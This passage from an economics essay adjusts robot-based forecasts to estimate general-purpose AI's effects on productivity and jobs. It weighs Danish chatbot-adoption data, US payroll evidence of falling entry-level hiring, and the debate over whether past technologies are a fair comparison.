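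To apply the rule, a forecaster lists the tasks that the technology can do at a competitive cost, finds the occupations that consist largely of those tasks, and works out how much of each group of workers' time goes into those occupations. Suppose a technology can do 40% of clerical work and nothing else. If clerical jobs take up 25% of middle-educated workers' hours and 5% of graduates' hours, the technology can do 10% of the first group's work and 2% of the second's.

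These percentages measure exposure, not job losses. If buyers respond strongly enough, the industries that employ the clerks could grow and need more of them for the other 60% of clerical work. If the response is weak, hours will fall, and the harm to each clerk will depend on how quickly the change comes and what other work is available.

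## Adjusting the estimates for general-purpose AI

Industrial robots do a short list of tasks, such as welding, assembly and handling materials. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of cognitive task, so its list is far longer, and it is still growing. This difference affects nearly every number in a forecast based on robots, raising some and lowering others.

### The share of tasks machines can do

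Graetz and Michaels assume in their model that robots can do only a fraction of all tasks, so some work is left for people however cheap robots become. That assumption was safe for robot arms but is less safe for AI. As the share of tasks that machines can do rises, the effect on a forecast grows faster than the share itself.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and machines take over some of those hours at negligible cost. If they take over the first ten, output per hour of human work rises by 11%. If they have already taken over 80, taking over ten more doubles it, because people then work ten hours instead of 20. A straight-line extrapolation from robots is therefore reasonable while AI does a small part of the work, but much too low once it does most of it. If AI can't do 20 of the 100 hours, output per hour of human work can rise at most fivefold, however good AI becomes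 at the other 80.

Jobs become harder to sustain as machines take over a larger share of the work. To keep total hours steady, sales need to grow by 11% if machines do 10 of every 100 hours, but tenfold if they do 90. Few products have buyers that responsive to lower prices. If AI can do a wider range of tasks, the productivity forecast should be higher, the employment forecast more pessimistic, and the margin of error on both wider.

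### Speed and cost

Robots spread as their prices fell, and each one had to be bought and fitted into a production line. Earlier general-purpose technologies also spread slowly. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), the economist Michael Webb says that electricity and information technology each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption, although they arrived almost 80 years apart.

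His best example is the telephone exchange. Inventors had an automatic version by 1892, but the number of human operators in the United States peaked only in 1920, and the last of them worked until about 1980. Although AT&T was a monopoly and could automate when it chose, it had to pay for new equipment at every exchange, which saved many salaries in a city but might save only one in a village.

AI largely avoids this problem because a village office can use the same chatbot as a bank's headquarters without installing anything. Employers still have to reorganise work, and the best data on this come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers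 had used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily.

An adoption figure of 93% is weak evidence of how much work has changed. Regulation slows change further. Webb gives the example of a language model that prescribes medicine. He thought this was already technically possible in 2023, but doctors' associations have strong reasons to oppose it. A forecaster should assume a shorter period than the robot study's 14 years, but should not shorten it in proportion to how fast people sign up for chatbots.

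### Who is exposed

Webb also compared the text of patents with descriptions of what people do at work to measure which jobs robots, software and AI each threaten. For instance, if many AI patents describe diagnosing a condition, a job that involves diagnosis gets a high score for AI. He then ranked jobs by pay.

Exposure to robots is highest in low-paid jobs and falls steadily as pay rises. Exposure to software is highest in middle-paid jobs. Exposure to AI rises with pay through most of the range, peaks at about the 88th percentile, and drops only at the very top, where chief executives are. The first two patterns roughly match the groups that lost out in Michaels's studies of robots and computers, which is some reason to trust the third. The AI patents Webb used predate modern language models, but he told Rodriguez and colleagues that researchers at OpenAI found basically the same pattern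 with a measure built around GPT-4.

This reverses the usual expectation about inequality. If AI reduces demand for accountants more than for cleaners, the pay gap between them could narrow, even if the owners of AI companies grow much richer. But Webb points out that many of the exposed jobs are the most regulated, and doctors and lawyers can protect themselves in ways that assemblers couldn't. Losses may therefore fall mainly on well-educated people in unlicensed jobs, such as programmers and marketing staff.

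The productivity forecast also rises when the exposed work is well paid. A tenth of all working hours accounts for 5% of the national wage bill if the workers earn half the average wage, and 20% if they earn twice the average. Saving the same number of hours is therefore worth four times as much in the better-paid work.

### Where displaced workers can go

Past automation left people with other things to do, and Michaels, Redding and Rauch's *Task specialization in U.S. Cities from 1880 to 2000* traces what many of them did. The three economists measured what each occupation involves using more than 3,000 verbs from over 12,000 job descriptions in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalogue of jobs. A description with many verbs such as "advise" and "negotiate" points to interactive work, while "weld" and "lift" point to manual work. The economists then combined these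 measures with data on workers from 1880 to 2000.

Interactive occupations gained a larger share of employment within sectors, so the shift wasn't just a move from farms and factories to services. They also gained more in metropolitan areas than elsewhere. In the working-paper version, Michaels, Rauch and Redding (2013) link the shift to better transport and communication, which let cities specialise in work that depends on contact between people, but they call this evidence suggestive. The study doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show that displaced welders became advisers.

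"Task Specialization in U.S. Cities from 1880 to 2000" shows that work grew in interactive jobs over those 120 years, and AI can now do a good deal of that work. Advising a customer, explaining a contract and drafting a reply are language tasks. Interactive jobs that depend on physical presence, personal trust or legal responsibility are safer, but they offer fewer options than interactive work as a whole offered earlier generations. This is a reason to expect longer spells without work and larger pay cuts than robots caused.

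Geography has the opposite effect. Robots affected places like Detroit, and Webb says the people hurt worst by automation or trade are older workers in towns with one large employer, where pay often falls permanently by around 25%. Interactive work is concentrated in cities, where someone who loses an office job has more employers to try.

### Research

AI can help with research, including research on AI itself, whereas the robots that build cars can't design better robots. Coefficients estimated from 1993 to 2007 robot data therefore don't capture this effect of AI.

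The difference matters because research affects the rate of growth, not only the level of output. Suppose research normally adds 1% a year to productivity and AI makes research 25% faster. Research then adds 1.25% a year for as long as the speed-up lasts. After 20 years, productivity is about 5% higher than it would have been without AI, and the gap is still widening. It would widen more slowly if new ideas kept getting harder to find.

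AI could speed up its own development. Suppose one improvement in AI takes 12 months and makes further research 20% faster. If the next improvement needs 10% more work, it takes 11 months, and progress accelerates. If it needs 30% more work, it takes 13 months, and progress slows. Limited computing power may also slow progress, because an AI system that writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. The evidence on robots can't settle which case applies, because diminishing returns to installing robots in factories are different from diminishing returns to research. Like Growiec's accelerating growth, the possibility that AI speeds up its own development belongs in a separate scenario.

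### The adjusted prior and the evidence since 2022

Leaving that scenario aside, suppose AI reaches half the economy in ten years and raises productivity there by 50 to 100% as much as robots did. It would then add about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.36 for robots in Graetz and Michaels's estimate and 0.25 to 0.3 in the later replication. This estimate is a judgement, but it is specific enough to test. The adjusted prior for jobs is that total employment will change little at first, but some people whose tasks AI can do will lose work, and more of them will be well educated than in the past.

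The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how earnings changed after chatbots arrived for workers who adopted them and similar workers who didn't. The difference was close to zero, and they can rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Even daily users and people who reported large productivity gains earned no more than they otherwise would have.

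The Danish study is strong evidence against a rapid upheaval by the end of 2024, but it barely weakens the robot-based prior. If chatbot users' pay rose by only 8% as much as their productivity, as in the robot study, a 16% productivity gain would raise their pay by about 1.3%, too little for the Danish study to rule out. The study also misses anything that affects adopters and non-adopters alike. A marketing agency without chatbots may lose work because its clients now write their own copy, and the comparison would then make the adopters look better off than they are.

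The most worrying American figures concern people just starting work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

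Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. As Webb explained in 2023, people leave jobs all the time, so a firm that automates can often just stop replacing them. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to take over tasks rather than to help with them, which is hard to explain without AI.

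But Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly present these as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they control for education. More and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. Interest rates look like a poorer explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates affect overall employment but do not account well for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

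In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among early-career workers in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Other firms may have been hiring less in anticipation of AI or losing business to competitors that used it, or something other than AI may have been reducing junior hiring in both countries. The American data run 18 months longer, through a period when AI improved a great deal, so the Danish result doesn't rule out that AI has since become a cause. For now, it is reasonable to attribute some of the 19% to AI, but nobody can say how much.

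*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a broader figure that attracted attention in November 2026. A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–19 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

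The shortfall depends heavily on the trend used. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and got a gap twice as large. (He also seems to count more jobs as white-collar, since his 3 million is 8% of the trend level, which implies a total of over 37 million.) Such a gap includes the effects of everything that has changed employment since 2019. The report's own researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, so 1.5 million is better read as the total shortfall to be explained than as a count of jobs lost to AI.

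There is less direct evidence on productivity. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. If they each save one hour of an eight-hour day, that is about 2.4% of all working time there. The true figure could be higher, since other workers save smaller amounts, but it is far below 16%. The savings are also self-reported, and they don't translate directly into extra output. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, but nobody measured the value of those tasks.

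National figures look better but are harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information and professional services, which together produce over 40% of US GDP, are expanding while shedding jobs, so output per worker must be rising. It is unknown how much of the rise comes from AI and how much from firms undoing earlier over-hiring. None of this evidence gives a forecaster much reason to move far above or below 0.4 to 0.8 points a year.

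### Are past technologies a fair comparison?

Economists who expect AI to follow earlier technologies can point to a long record of failed predictions. In 2016, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. He was largely right about the technology but wrong that hospitals would not need new radiologists. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, and that the United States is short of radiologists.

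In *Messy Jobs* (2026), Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together. A radiologist reads a scan, checks it against the patient's history, judges how urgent it is, talks to colleagues and signs the report. When AI makes one of these tasks cheaper, people may want more of the whole service. Webb recounts a similar effect from cash machines. Each bank branch needed fewer staff, so banks opened more branches, and total branch employment rose. On this view, AI would have to do almost everything in a job, at an acceptable risk, before the job disappeared, and until then each remaining task would become more valuable.

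Those who see no precedent can accept all of that. They argue that every one of these cases depends on people still being better than machines at something. Cash machines, for example, could not sell mortgages. If AI can do nearly all tasks, it will also take most of the new tasks that appear, leaving displaced workers with no other work to move into. Past false alarms are weak evidence against this view. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Such machines did not arrive, so his mistake is not evidence about what would happen to workers if they did.

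Economists usually answer the worry that AI will leave people without work by pointing to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, it would make sense to use scarce AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. This guarantees people some work, but the work may not pay well. If an AI system can do an hour's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person $20 for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

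Robots are a fair comparison for AI as long as it does only part of the work in most jobs, rather than nearly all of it. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far and how soon AI's share of tasks will rise. Falling employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it.

Pay for work that AI does not yet do would be much more informative. If past technologies are a good guide, people who leave exposed occupations will find other jobs, and tasks that only humans can do will pay at least as well as before. If AI has no precedent, pay for those tasks will also fall, nationwide and for years, as displaced workers compete for the work and AI starts to do it. There is one warning sign for young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data to June 2026. Growth in less exposed jobs has not made up for the losses elsewhere, and total employment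 at ages 22 to 25 is about 2% lower than in November 2022. Employment has grown in every older group, and so far firms have adjusted by hiring less, not by cutting base pay.
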